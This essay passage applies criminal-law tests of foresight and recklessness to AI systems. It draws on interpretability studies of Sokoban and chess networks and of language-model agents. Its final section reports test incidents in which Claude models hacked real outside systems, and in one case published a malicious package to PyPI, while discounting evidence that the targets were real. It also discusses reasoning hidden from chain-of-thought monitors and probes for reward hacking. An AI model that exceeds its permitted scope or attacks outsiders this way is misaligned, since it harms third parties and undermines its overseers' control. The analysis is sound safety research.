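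A warehouse robot with a similar network could represent its route through the short aisle several turns ahead. It might represent workers only as it does walls, as negative values that block a route. The robot would then plan its way around people competently without representing anything that could happen to them.

### A push that ruins the level

To foresee a harmful result, the network would have to represent more than its own next moves. A probe that decodes "the agent will push this box up" shows what the agent will do and where the box will go, but not whether the network represents that the level will then be unsolvable.

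Some levels that Bush and colleagues designed come close to testing this. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. The obvious move, pushing the first box onto its target, seals the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent solved at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors without extra time, but it needed to stand still for three steps to do as well with the longest. In their illustrated long-corridor examples, the network at first planned to make that push. While the agent stood still, a planned route extended back from the far end of the corridor to the entrance, and the plan changed to pushing the first box out of the way.

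The network could have changed its plan without representing that the original push would have blocked the corridor and made the level unsolvable. The new route ran through the entrance, which was reason enough to put the box somewhere else. In the cases where the agent did make the level unsolvable, the route had probably not reached the entrance in time. If so, the network, like the boys in *R v G*, did not foresee the danger.

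Other evidence hints that the network marks some pushes as bad. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their edits tended to fail when the intended push would have caused a simple *deadlock*, for instance by putting a box against a wall that it would later have to leave. They therefore also tried the other three directions for each push, and counted a success if any of them worked without causing such a deadlock. The success rate rose from 49.3% to 82.5%. The network seems to resist pushes that cause deadlocks, but the researchers point out that they edited only one square, so contradictory information in the others may have disrupted the network. A learned rule against pushing boxes to the wall, which requires no prediction, could also explain the resistance.

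The agent also sometimes walks in a circle before it touches a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Its plans were worse at the start of these circles, scoring 51% against 68% at comparable moments. When it was made to stand still for six steps before moving, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. Taufeeque and colleagues infer that the agent has learned to gain time this way while it finishes its plan. The network may pause because its plan is incomplete, without having foreseen any danger.

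Once a level has become unsolvable, the agent reportedly goes round in circles until time runs out. This suggests that the network can detect that a level is lost. But the circling starts only after the push that made the level unsolvable, so it is not evidence of foresight.

The main experiments in these studies do not directly test whether the network represents the bad result of a push it is about to make. Researchers could collect positions just before the agent makes a push that a solver identifies as fatal, and match them with positions where a similar push is harmless. They could then train a probe on the network's activity to distinguish the two kinds of position, and check that it does better than a probe given only the board. If strengthening the "fatal" signal made the agent choose a different push, the network would probably be using that signal as a warning.

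That would still test a result that lowers the agent's reward. Training discourages any fatal push that the network can predict, so those it still makes are likely to be mostly ones it did not predict. An injury in the warehouse is more like the agent shoving a fifth box, which has no target, into a corner. Nobody can ever move the box again, but the agent can still finish the level and earn the same reward. The network would probably represent the push, because the box could get in the way of the others, but it would not need to represent that the box was stuck for good. Similarly, the robot needs to represent that a worker is blocking the aisle, but not that the worker will be hurt.

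### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search program, which uses the rules of chess to try out possible moves. The network has two outputs. The *policy head* gives each legal move a probability, and the *value head* estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that Leela's network learns from games the engine plays against itself. Training adjusts the policy head to match how often the search visited each move. Leela is therefore model-free only when it runs without the search, and even then it has learned by imitating a search that used the rules of chess. The Sokoban network had no search to imitate, so it is better evidence of what reward alone can produce.

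In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues reported that Leela's network looks ahead even without the search. They used puzzles with a single winning line of play and focused on the third move, the player's next move after the opponent's reply. In one experiment, they altered a position slightly, for instance by adding a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the activity for one square at a time from the altered run into the original run, a technique called *activation patching*. Copying the activity for the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect on whether the network chose the right first move.

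They also found a part of the network that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Cutting this connection made the network much less likely to choose the right move. Probes could also predict the third move from the network's activity before anyone had moved. In 2025, Diogo Cruz extended these findings and reported that the network can process information up to the seventh move.

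This look-ahead serves the same purpose as the routes in Sokoban, because the future moves are steps towards winning. Few consequences in chess would count as side effects, since almost anything that happens on the board can affect who wins.

### Winning moves that the network drops

Jenner and colleagues studied puzzles that the network solved, while Sandmann and colleagues looked at its failures. They connected the activity after each of the network's 15 layers to the policy head, as if the later layers had contributed nothing, to see which move the network favoured at that stage. They found 8,648 *forgotten puzzles*, in which an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move. Most of these puzzles require giving up a piece.

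In one of them, the player can win the opponent's queen by sacrificing a rook. The network favours the sacrifice until the last layer, which switches to a quiet king move. The last row of the table shows the value head's estimate when the researchers gave it the position after each move.

| | Rook sacrifice | King move |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after layer 10 | 82.7% | 0.3% |
| Probability after layer 12 | 80.7% | 6.2% |
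| Probability after layer 13 | 50.8% | 30.4% |
| Probability in the final output | 31.6% | 53.0% |
| Estimated chance of winning after the move | 99.5% | 0.9% |

Sandmann and colleagues used the forgotten puzzles to repeat Jenner and colleagues' experiments. They were testing the simplest explanation, that look-ahead fails in these puzzles and the earlier layers found the winning move by luck. The square of the third move again had an unusually large effect. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Probes on an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, which suggests that part of the gap comes from the positions themselves.

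Look-ahead also still influenced the output. In one puzzle with a forced checkmate in two moves, the final output gave the winning move a probability of only 5.8%. Cutting a single connection, one of 4,096 in that part of the network, reduced this to 1.0%. So the network was using the information about the third move, but something else outweighed it.

The network seems to drop the winning move because it has learned to prefer safe play. In 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles, it replaced the winning move with a quiet one. The researchers found that the late layers more strongly favoured moves that kept the player's own king safe or reduced the opponent's threats. When they edited the activity in layer 13 to weaken the network's preference for reducing threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

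This is strong evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but the edit did more than restore dropped solutions. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before, and failed 129 that the original network had solved. The edit seems to have made Leela play more boldly in general, which helps in puzzles because many of them reward a sacrifice.

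The network's training method does not favor this caution in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move. These positions probably never came up in training, and the network seems to have applied a habit that works well in ordinary games. The complete engine often recovers the winning move if its search has enough time.

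The forgotten puzzles suggest that it is risky to infer what a network predicted from what it did. If the warehouse robot injures somebody, its network may have represented the injury beforehand and still chosen the aisle out of habit. The opposite inference is just as risky, because a prediction of injury found in the network may not have affected the route.

A prediction can matter in law even if it doesn't determine the act. A reckless person is aware of a risk and goes ahead anyway, so a court could find that a robot was aware of a danger even though it acted out of habit. But the court would first have to decide whether a prediction represented in one part of a network and overridden in another counts as the robot's expectation.

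### Conflicting expectations in one network

The policy and value heads of Leela's network can favor different moves. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy head chose.

The disagreement is less direct than it sounds, because the researchers obtained the 97.0% figure by giving the value head the position after each move. When the network chooses a move, the value head receives only the current position. In the puzzle with the rook sacrifice, it estimated a 20.0% chance of winning and a 71.8% chance of losing from that position, which did not indicate that the sacrifice would work. It produced the 99.5% estimate only when given the position after the sacrifice.

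That estimate resembles the belief that Stich's men might have formed only when asked about the girl's pupils. If the value head assigns a low value to a disastrous position when given one, that is good evidence that the network could have foreseen the disaster. This is closer to the test for negligence than to the test for recklessness.

The look-ahead in the middle layers is a better candidate for an expectation held at the time, because it was active during the choice and affected the probabilities of the moves. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranked first just before the network's final processing step. The prediction in Leela reaches the part of the network that makes the decision, unlike the imagined pattern that only tightens the robot's grip.

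A court would still have to decide which part speaks for the agent. Suppose the middle layers of the warehouse robot's network represent a worker being struck in the short aisle, the last layer selects the aisle anyway, and the value head gives the aisle a high value throughout. There are several ways to decide, and none works very well:

- **The part that selects the action.** This is simple, but the final output contains only a probability for each route. It includes no expectation about results, so on this view a policy would never foresee anything.
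- **Any part that holds the information.** On this view the robot foresaw the injury. But so would a robot in which the prediction only controlled the grip, which Stich would not count as a belief.
- **Any part whose predictions reach the decision.** This fits Stich's idea that beliefs are widely available to the rest of the system, and it would count the middle layers. It needs a threshold, however, because a prediction can influence a decision very slightly.

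The third option seems the most defensible because it at least requires that the prediction could have changed what the robot did. It also resembles how the law treats people. A driver who briefly thinks of a pedestrian and then turns the corner out of habit has still thought of the pedestrian. Under *Stephenson*, she could be reckless even if she had pushed the thought out of her mind.

The comparison is limited because a person who suppresses a thought usually has a motive, such as anger or the wish to get home. Leela's late layers apply a general preference instilled by training, and nothing suggests that they suppress the sacrifice because considering it would be inconvenient. The layers also run in a fixed order, so the network cannot go back and re-evaluate the sacrifice before it moves. It may be more accurate to describe the layers as successive stages of one judgment, in which case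 the middle layers contain only a provisional conclusion. People also briefly entertain possibilities and then reject them, without having believed them all.

Treating two parts of a network as separate actors is also problematic because, unlike the safety manager and the driver, they do not exist independently, and researchers could divide the same network in several ways. Whether the network contained one expectation or two conflicting ones might then depend on how they divided it.

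### Applying the tests of belief and foresight

These networks' representations of their own moves do fairly well when judged by Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for a belief-like state and by the four questions a court would ask about foresight.

| | Sokoban network | Chess network without search |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | High for coming pushes | Good for the third move, lower in forgotten puzzles |
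| Coherence | Routes usually join up, and conflicts between them tend to disappear | Middle layers and final output can favour different moves |
| Uniformity | One probe works for every square, and plans form in levels with extra boxes | The same methods reveal look-ahead across thousands of puzzles |
| Use | Editing a route usually changes what the agent does in simple levels | Cutting a connection changes the choice of move, but other preferences can outweigh look-ahead |
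| What result? | Where the boxes and the agent will go | Moves in a winning line |
| How likely? | No measured probability | Chances of winning, drawing or losing the game |
| Whose expectation? | The network's | The network's, but its parts can conflict |
| At the time of acting? | Yes | Yes |

The Sokoban network comes close to meeting all four conditions for its planned pushes. It contains working knowledge of where a pushed box will land, so it is no longer reasonable to claim that a model-free policy cannot predict what its actions will do, as Ashton and Franklin's argument assumes. Ashton's definition of direct intent depends on the agent's own estimate of what its action can cause, and the network's planned routes could supply part of that estimate.

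Stich's test of integration is harder to apply. The routes interact with information about walls, targets and other boxes, so they are much less isolated than the shift of dots in his example. But they affect only movements on the board, because the network does nothing else. By contrast, a person who believes that a box is about to roll downhill can use that belief in different ways, such as shouting a warning, fetching a rope or refusing to stand below it.

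The most serious gap is that researchers have convincingly decoded only future events that help these two networks win, or moves the networks plan to make on the way. Courts mostly ask about results the actor had no use for, such as the harm from the escaping gas in *Cunningham*. A probe that reads out the robot's route, however accurately, would not reveal whether the robot expected such a result.

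The experiments also reveal little about how likely a network considers a particular consequence, and likelihood is what separates recklessness from oblique intent. Sokoban can't be used to compare a 20% risk with a virtual certainty, because the same push always has the same effect. A strong activation in the path channels can't simply be read as a high probability, because a route can win by connecting first or because a kernel favours one direction. Leela's value head produces probabilities, but only for the result of the whole game, so a 71.8% chance of losing doesn't show whether the network expects to lose its queen or to be checkmated.

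It is easier to establish what a network represented before it acted than what a human defendant foresaw. The probes in both games read activity from before the network moved, and an investigator with the network's weights and inputs can recover that activity by rerunning the network. If the network has a memory, as the DRC does, the investigator would need the inputs from the start of the episode, because what the network represents at each step depends partly on what it carried over from the previous one. If a robot with such a network kept only the last camera image before an injury, part of the evidence would be lost.

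## Experiments on language-model agents

Unlike a network that plays Sokoban, a language model can report what it expects an action to do, either by writing a prediction before it acts or by answering investigators' questions about the consequences. Many AI agents now consist of a language model and ordinary code that writes the model's prompts, runs the tools it selects and passes the results back to it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code a *harness*.

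These agents are a mixed case because engineers train the model in two stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Much of that text describes consequences, and a model must learn that heavy machines break legs to predict accident reports well. Engineers then train it to complete tasks, commonly by model-free reinforcement learning. The model has therefore learned from descriptions of thousands of injuries before it receives any reward, whereas the deep network in the warehouse had no training incentive to learn about injuries that didn't affect its reward.

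Knowing that robots can injure people is different from expecting that this trip may injure the worker in the aisle. Text also mostly records what people did and what followed, and Yu's argument implies that the agent's own actions can have different consequences.

Suppose a language model now chooses the warehouse robot's route. To check whether it expects an injury, investigators could ask it, read the reasoning it writes before choosing, or examine the activity inside its network.

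### Predictions in a simulated household

Some agents predict the result of each possible action before choosing one, and their designers usually attribute the benefit to the model's knowledge of how the world works. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested this in ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of a household where an agent has to find, heat, clean or move objects. The study collected 1,590 decisions, each with four candidate actions. One of the four was impossible at that moment, such as taking an object from a shelf the agent had already left. A planning program that had the location of everything determined the best action.

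The model rated each action from 1 to 9, and the agent took the highest-rated one. Each action came with a short note, and only the note differed between conditions. In the main condition, the note was the same model's prediction of what the agent would observe next. Other notes served as placebos. The table gives the percentage of decisions that each of three open models got right. Guessing would get about 26% right.

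| Note beside each action | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Neutral text of the same length | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Its predictions, attached to the wrong actions | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| What would really happen | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| The same, with success and failure swapped | 57.9 | 77.8 | 75.5 |

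True observations raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points and misleading notes lowered it, so the models were using the notes. The models' own predictions made almost no difference to accuracy.

In one decision, Llama's agent stood at a garbage can where it had just seen the CD it needed. Without notes, it gave its highest rating, 7.34, to taking the CD, the best move. It then predicted that going to the garbage can, where it already stood, would reveal the CD. With this prediction as a note, the rating for the useless move rose from 6.82 to 7.47, and the agent chose it. When the note contained the true result, "Nothing happens", the rating fell to 5.04.

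Chen and Chen traced the lack of benefit to predictions about whether an action would work at all. Llama predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions. The larger models did so for only about a quarter, but they rarely chose impossible actions even without notes. Their predictions were also most reliable when their ratings had already put the impossible action last. But Llama's accuracy rose by 5 points when it received Qwen's predictions instead of its own.

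The results changed when the agents played whole games. Qwen solved 109 of 134 new games (81.3%) without notes, 121 (90.3%) with its own predictions, and 119 with true observations. Yet when the agent looked for an object in an unvisited place because it had predicted the object would be there, it found the object only 32% of the time, though this was still twice as often as on first visits without predictions.

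According to Chen and Chen, the predictions helped because they restated what the agent already believed. In a long game, the model has to search its history to work out what an action implies, and a prediction puts the relevant part next to the action. The agent made fewer pointless return visits because its predictions repeated what it had already seen in those places. Qwen solved 117 games with notes that recalled earlier observations but predicted nothing, and 102 when the researchers attached its predictions to the wrong actions.

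Predictions raised the number of games Gemma solved from 95 to 103, but it had solved 104 when it took its first choice without rating anything. The predictions seem mostly to have offset losses caused by the rating step. The whole-game results come from a single run per condition, in a simulation where the same action always has the same result.

### A written forecast as evidence

Chen and Chen interpret a model's forecast as possible evidence of foresight, because it can express an expectation the model already had. The two larger models avoided impossible actions before anyone asked them for a prediction, so information about what would work was already affecting their choices. This partly answers the worry that a question creates the belief it is supposed to reveal, as Stich suspected of the men who looked at the retouched photograph.

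A forecast may not reflect such a belief. Without notes, Llama's ratings separated possible from impossible actions no better than chance, and its predictions mostly described the action's intended effect. If a model like this predicted a smooth trip down the short aisle, investigators could not conclude that it had considered the workers and ruled out an injury.

The forecasts' lack of probabilities matters more in law than their many errors. Someone who thinks her keys are in one of three drawers expects that each might contain them, even though she will be wrong about most of the drawers she opens. Qwen's notes, however, stated as fact that an object was in a cupboard, and they were right about a third of the time. A note that the robot will hit a worker could read like foresight of a virtual certainty when the model had only predicted a substantial risk. Investigators could ask the model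 for a probability, or have it write many forecasts of the same trip and count how many include an injury.

ALFWorld does not simulate injuries to people, and the prompts asked only what the agent would observe next. If a worker fell and was injured outside the view of a robot's camera, even a perfect prediction of the next image would not show the injury.

### Whether the written reasoning drives the choice

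Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. This reasoning could be plausible but have little to do with how the model reached its decision. Researchers can test this by changing the reasoning and checking whether the decision changes too.

*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) reports a test of 400 choices between two household actions, in which researchers inserted a plausible but incorrect argument for the worse action. The original model followed the argument 81.75% of the time. After extra training in judging actions, the model followed it 28.25% of the time. The retrained model chose correctly 86.50% of the time when it could write out its reasoning and 80.75% of the time when it could not.

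Changing a model's written reasoning may exaggerate how much the model depends on it, because the model can reread the altered text and follow it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, therefore left the text unchanged and altered the network's activity instead. Their puzzles required a model to follow a chain of two to six invented facts and write down the result of each step. For each step, they ran a second version of the puzzle with one fact changed, so that the step had a different result and led to a different known answer. They then copied the network's activity at that step from the second run into the first. If the model relied on the step, its final answer should have changed to the second version's answer.

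For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, this happened in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the activity was copied to a random place and 88.2% when the words were edited instead. In a still smaller model, the figure for copied activity fell from 68.4% on two-step puzzles to 29.7% on six-step ones, which means that much of what the model wrote on the longer puzzles did not determine its answers. These were all lookup puzzles, and a model could depend on its reasoning more or less when it makes decisions that have consequences.

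The model also keeps reasoning after it has settled on a choice. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the open model gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze, collect a key and unlock a door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. In the median decision, its preferred move stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning. When the model explicitly stated a decision in its reasoning, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, typically by more than 500 *tokens* (words or word fragments).

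The text still strongly influenced the model's choice. When given the reasoning from a different decision, the model put a probability of 60% to 67% on the move that went with that reasoning and 13% to 17% on its original move. Adding one sentence that recommended its second choice always switched its choice when its confidence was below 70%, and did so 62.5% of the time when its confidence was at least 95%.

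A warning that appears late in the reasoning may therefore not have affected the decision. This need not matter for recklessness, because the warning can still come before the action. For example, the model may select the short aisle and then output a warning that a worker could get hurt, all before the robot moves. Similarly, a driver who notices a pedestrian after deciding to turn, but before turning, is aware of the risk when she acts.

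Conclusions are harder to draw when the reasoning does not mention a danger. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report that better text prediction improves models' ability to reason without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning can also increase models' control over what their written reasoning contains. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. If a model can work out the risk to a worker without writing about it, a chain of thought that covers only delivery times is weak evidence that the model overlooked the risk.

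Training might strengthen the connection between a model's written reasoning and its choices. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a reward that is 30% higher for a correct decision if cutting the reasoning short would have changed that decision. This encourages the model to depend on what it writes, but doesn't require it to write down everything it depends on, so it could still leave out the workers.

### Knowing a consequence without acting on it

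A model can also write a correct analysis and then fail to act on it, which researchers call the *knowing-doing gap*. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a model repeatedly chose between options with unknown payoffs. It scored each option by combining the option's average payoff so far with a bonus if it had seldom been tried. The calculations pointed to the right option 89% of the time, but the model tended to stick with the best option it had already tried.

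Okcu and colleagues found examples that are closer to foresight. In separate runs, they asked the model questions about the maze, including whether a given move would hit a wall. In three cases they describe, the model correctly answered that a direction was blocked, although it had chosen to move that way. They also looked at 161 points where the model's preference switched from a best move to a worse one. At 66 of these points, it correctly answered all six questions about its current situation, so a mistake about those facts could not explain the switch.

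Writing out the reasoning seemed to help the model use information it already had. The researchers used the network's activity to estimate where the model represented itself as being, then calculated how much worse its move was than the best move from there. This gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. However, the estimated position was correct less often after reasoning, 13.1% of the time compared with 34.8% before.

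*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a similar gap in medicine. Doctors wrote a set of patient cases, some of them hazardous. A classifier trained on the activity of Qwen 2.5 7B scored 98.2% at separating the hazardous cases from the others, where guessing would score 50%. The model's written answers identified only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper describes the 53-point difference as a gap between what the model knows and what it does, but the two figures measure different things. The classifier's score reflects how well it ranks cases by danger, while the second figure also depends on how readily the model reports a hazard. A model that reported a hazard in every case would identify 100% of them, even if it couldn't tell hazardous cases from safe ones. The researchers also trained the classifier on the correct labels, so it may have learned to combine information that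 the model itself never combined.

A model that knows what an action will do and takes it anyway may be reckless. But the maze and the payoff task differ from the warehouse because the model gains nothing from its mistakes, so indifference cannot explain why it walks into a wall. More likely, it had the information but failed to use it when choosing. If the same model sent the robot into a crowded aisle, its correct answer afterwards would fit either explanation. A version of the devaluation test could help distinguish them. If the model chose the detour once investigators told it that an injury would cancel the delivery bonus, it had probably lacked a reason to use the information, not the ability.

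### Reading the network before it acts

A model's internal activity could in principle reveal an expectation that the model neither wrote down nor acted on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to translate this activity into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model learns to describe a pattern of activity in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so a description that leaves out important information tends to score badly.

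Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this method to examine it. They found cases in which the model appeared to believe it was being tested but did not say so in its output, and they checked these findings with other methods. Such checks are necessary because the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions. A description could include a plausible detail that corresponds to nothing the model was using, if that detail helps the second copy or does it no harm.

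In a statement of December 3, 2026, Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on explaining networks completely but now gives priority to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic wants better ways to inspect a model's internal activity, partly out of concern that models will do more of their thinking without writing it down, so that people who monitor only the text will catch fewer problems. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read this activity directly. Lindsey adds that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is very close to the question a criminal court would ask. Researchers conducting an investigation can spend weeks on a single decision and compare several methods, which a monitor cannot do. But a court that relied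 on one translated sentence would skip the independent checks that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made.

*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, reports a pattern of internal activity that accompanies reward hacking, or earning a reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Probes for this pattern caught cases that monitors of the written reasoning had missed. This suggests that a model can represent internally what kind of thing it is doing without writing about it, but does not show that it predicts the consequences. The thief in *Cunningham* knew that he was stealing, but the court also needed to know whether he had foreseen harm from the gas.

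The other readings have a similar limit, since they concern whether a test is under way, where the agent is in the maze, or whether a patient's case is hazardous. The hazard classifier comes nearest to predicting harm, but it detects danger in the patient's condition, not in something the model is about to do. Anthropic's researchers are also improving tools that read the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*), and an expected injury could be one of those steps.

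To count as strong evidence of foresight, a reading would also have to pass an intervention test. Okcu and colleagues could predict fairly well from the network's activity how decided the model was, but they had little success in changing its move by editing that activity. A push towards a particular move worked 3.6% of the time, no better than a random push. Replacing all the targeted activity, which covered the last 12 tokens of reasoning, redirected 20.8% of decisions. Edits to the Sokoban network's routes were far more effective. The researchers point out that their failed edits do not prove that the model ignores the information, because the edits may have changed the wrong part of the network.

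Researchers could test for foresight directly by giving an agent many tasks in which one convenient action has an unmentioned side effect, such as deleting files that a colleague still needs. They would record the network's activity before each action and check whether it differed between harmful deletions and similar-looking harmless ones. They would then change that activity and see whether the agent began to warn the colleague, make a backup or describe the consequences differently. The deletion alone would not show a lack of foresight, because an indifferent agent might expect the loss and go ahead.

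### When the signs disagree

| Sign | What it can contribute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer when asked | Reveals what the model can predict, and how likely it rates the result | The question may produce the prediction |
| Written reasoning | Dates from before the action | May leave out or misstate what affected the choice |
| Internal activity | Dates from before the action and may reveal what the text leaves out | Tools can misread it, and the model may not use the information |

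Suppose the language model sends the robot down the short aisle, someone gets hurt, and the model's written reasoning mentions only delivery times. Investigators restore a copy of the model to the moment before its choice and ask whether anyone could get hurt. It answers that the risk is about 20%. The investigators can repeat the question as often as they like, whereas Duff could only imagine asking Caldwell such a question as he lit the fire.

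The answer shows that the model could have predicted the injury. Whether it did depends on whether it was already using the information before anyone asked. If the model had also told the robot to sound its horn in the aisle, or had warned a supervisor, the answer probably reports an expectation it already had. If nothing else in its behaviour or internal activity suggests such an expectation, the question may have prompted it to work out the risk for the first time. In that case, a court should treat the answer as evidence of negligence at most, unless the court accepts general knowledge of the kind in *Murphy* as awareness.

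If the reasoning mentions the risk but no tool finds it in the network, the text should usually count for more, because the tools may have missed a prediction that is there. Investigators should also check that the warning depends on the facts. They could rerun the decision with an empty aisle and see whether the warning disappears. If the model adds "someone could be injured" to every plan, the warning is little evidence that it foresaw an injury on this trip.

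The opposite conflict occurs when the written reasoning describes the aisle as clear but the internal activity seems to represent a collision with a worker. The activity then deserves more weight than the text, provided that several methods support the same interpretation of it and that changing it affects more than one kind of output. Training can shape the text without removing the prediction, just as a driver can write "road clear" in her log while knowing that it isn't. If the model then denies the risk when asked, it may be concealing the prediction, or the prediction may be unable to reach the part of the network that produces answers. In the second case, the prediction would be more like one of Stich's subdoxastic states than a belief.

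If all three signs are absent, that would not prove, with present tools, that the model expected nothing. But the prosecution has to prove awareness, so a court applying *R v G* would have to acquit.

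## Recorded incidents and the question of whose foresight counts

In the summer of 2026, AI models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. The tests called for hacking, but only of practice targets. The models were trying to finish their exercises, so any harm to outsiders was a side effect. They wrote out their reasoning as they worked, so investigators have an unusually detailed account of what each model noticed before it acted.

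### What Anthropic's models thought they were attacking

On July 30, Anthropic reported finding three such incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a practice machine and find hidden text. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic thought at the time that the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of a simulation.

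In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which adds a fourth incident and revises that explanation. The company writes that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the real internet as a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary.

| Model | What it wrote about the outside systems | What it answered when investigators replayed the run and asked |
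|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Nearly always that they were simulated | Often admitted possible real effects early on, almost never later |
| Internal research model | That they were simulated, until it recognised a real company | Mostly that they were not real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | That its target was real but part of the exercise | Real in 89% of answers, authorised in 75% |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | That they were part of the exercise | Always that it had permission |

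Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part. When investigators asked it to divide its confidence among three explanations, it gave an average of 25% to the explanation that the company was real and had no connection to the exercise. A person who attacked a company while believing this would be taking a one-in-four risk of harming a stranger. But the question may have prompted the estimate, because the model questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When investigators added a notice prohibiting access, the share of reruns in which the model touched the company's system fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading.

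The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. Its belief seems to have affected its actions. When investigators reran the episode from that point, the model stopped every time they inserted a statement in its reasoning that the situation was real, and never when the statement called it a simulation. Without any insertion, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns.

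### Applying *R v G* to one run

Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package to PyPI, a public repository that supplies most software written in Python. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model then entered one company's live database. Anthropic believes all fifteen systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them.

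Under the test in *R v G*, a person who did this would be reckless if they were aware of a risk and unreasonably took it. The risk can concern circumstances as well as results, and the relevant circumstance here is that the repository was real.

**Was it aware of a risk?** At its 81st action, the model wrote that one obstacle "smells like the REAL internet". At the next, it considered whether it was in a simulation, reasoned that publishing the package in the real repository would be an unacceptable attack, and concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. Being fairly confident leaves some doubt. Shimmen, a martial arts expert who broke a shop window, lost his case because he believed he had eliminated most of the risk, but not all of it. When investigators replayed the run to this point and asked for the probability that the target was real, the model answered 5%. When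 they asked why it was going ahead at 5%, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less.

The model published the package at about its 1,400th action. Investigators replayed the run to many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. At about action 70, shortly after it committed to the plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when it published. By then, software had replaced the model's working history with a summary, which may have left out its earlier doubts.

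The best evidence of awareness therefore comes more than 1,300 actions before the harmful one. English law sometimes allows a murder conviction despite a gap between the intent to kill and the act that causes death. In *Thabo Meli v R* (1954), several men struck a victim, thought he was dead and rolled him over a cliff, where he died of exposure. They argued that this belief meant they had no intent to kill him when they left him there. The court treated the whole plan as one series of acts and upheld their murder convictions. A prosecutor could argue that the model's doubts while planning should count in the same way. But the men had already attacked their victim while they meant to kill him, whereas the model had done little more than choose a plan when it most clearly acknowledged the danger.

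The instructions stated that there was no internet access, which makes the risk the model took more reasonable. But it could have stopped or checked, and it stood to gain only a solved exercise. Even a 5% chance of attacking strangers seems too high to accept for a test score, and by the model's own reasoning the act was unacceptable if the repository was real.

The case therefore depends on whether the model was aware of the risk. A court might well find that it was aware when it adopted the plan, but it would be much harder to be sure that the model was still aware when it published.

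### Three readings of "discounted the evidence"

Anthropic describes the model as reckless, but it uses the word to mean a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could lead to harm. A model could meet that definition without suspecting that harm was possible.

The evidence of bias is strong. Investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of information from the run, one at a time, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labelled only about 1% as a sign of the real internet. So the model was able to identify the evidence correctly but, for some reason, didn't do so during the run.

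Suppose an actor on a film set has been told that his gun is loaded with blanks. He fires, and plaster falls from the wall behind his colleague. If he fires again, he has discounted this evidence, but he could have been thinking several different things.

| Reading | What the actor thinks | What would support the same reading of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Recklessness | The rounds may be live, but the scene needs finishing | Signs that it still treated the repository as possibly real when it published |
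| Wilful blindness | The rounds are very probably live, so he avoids looking | A strong suspicion, and avoidance of checks that would confirm it |
| Negligence | The plaster is a special effect | No suspicion at the time, though it could have read the evidence correctly |

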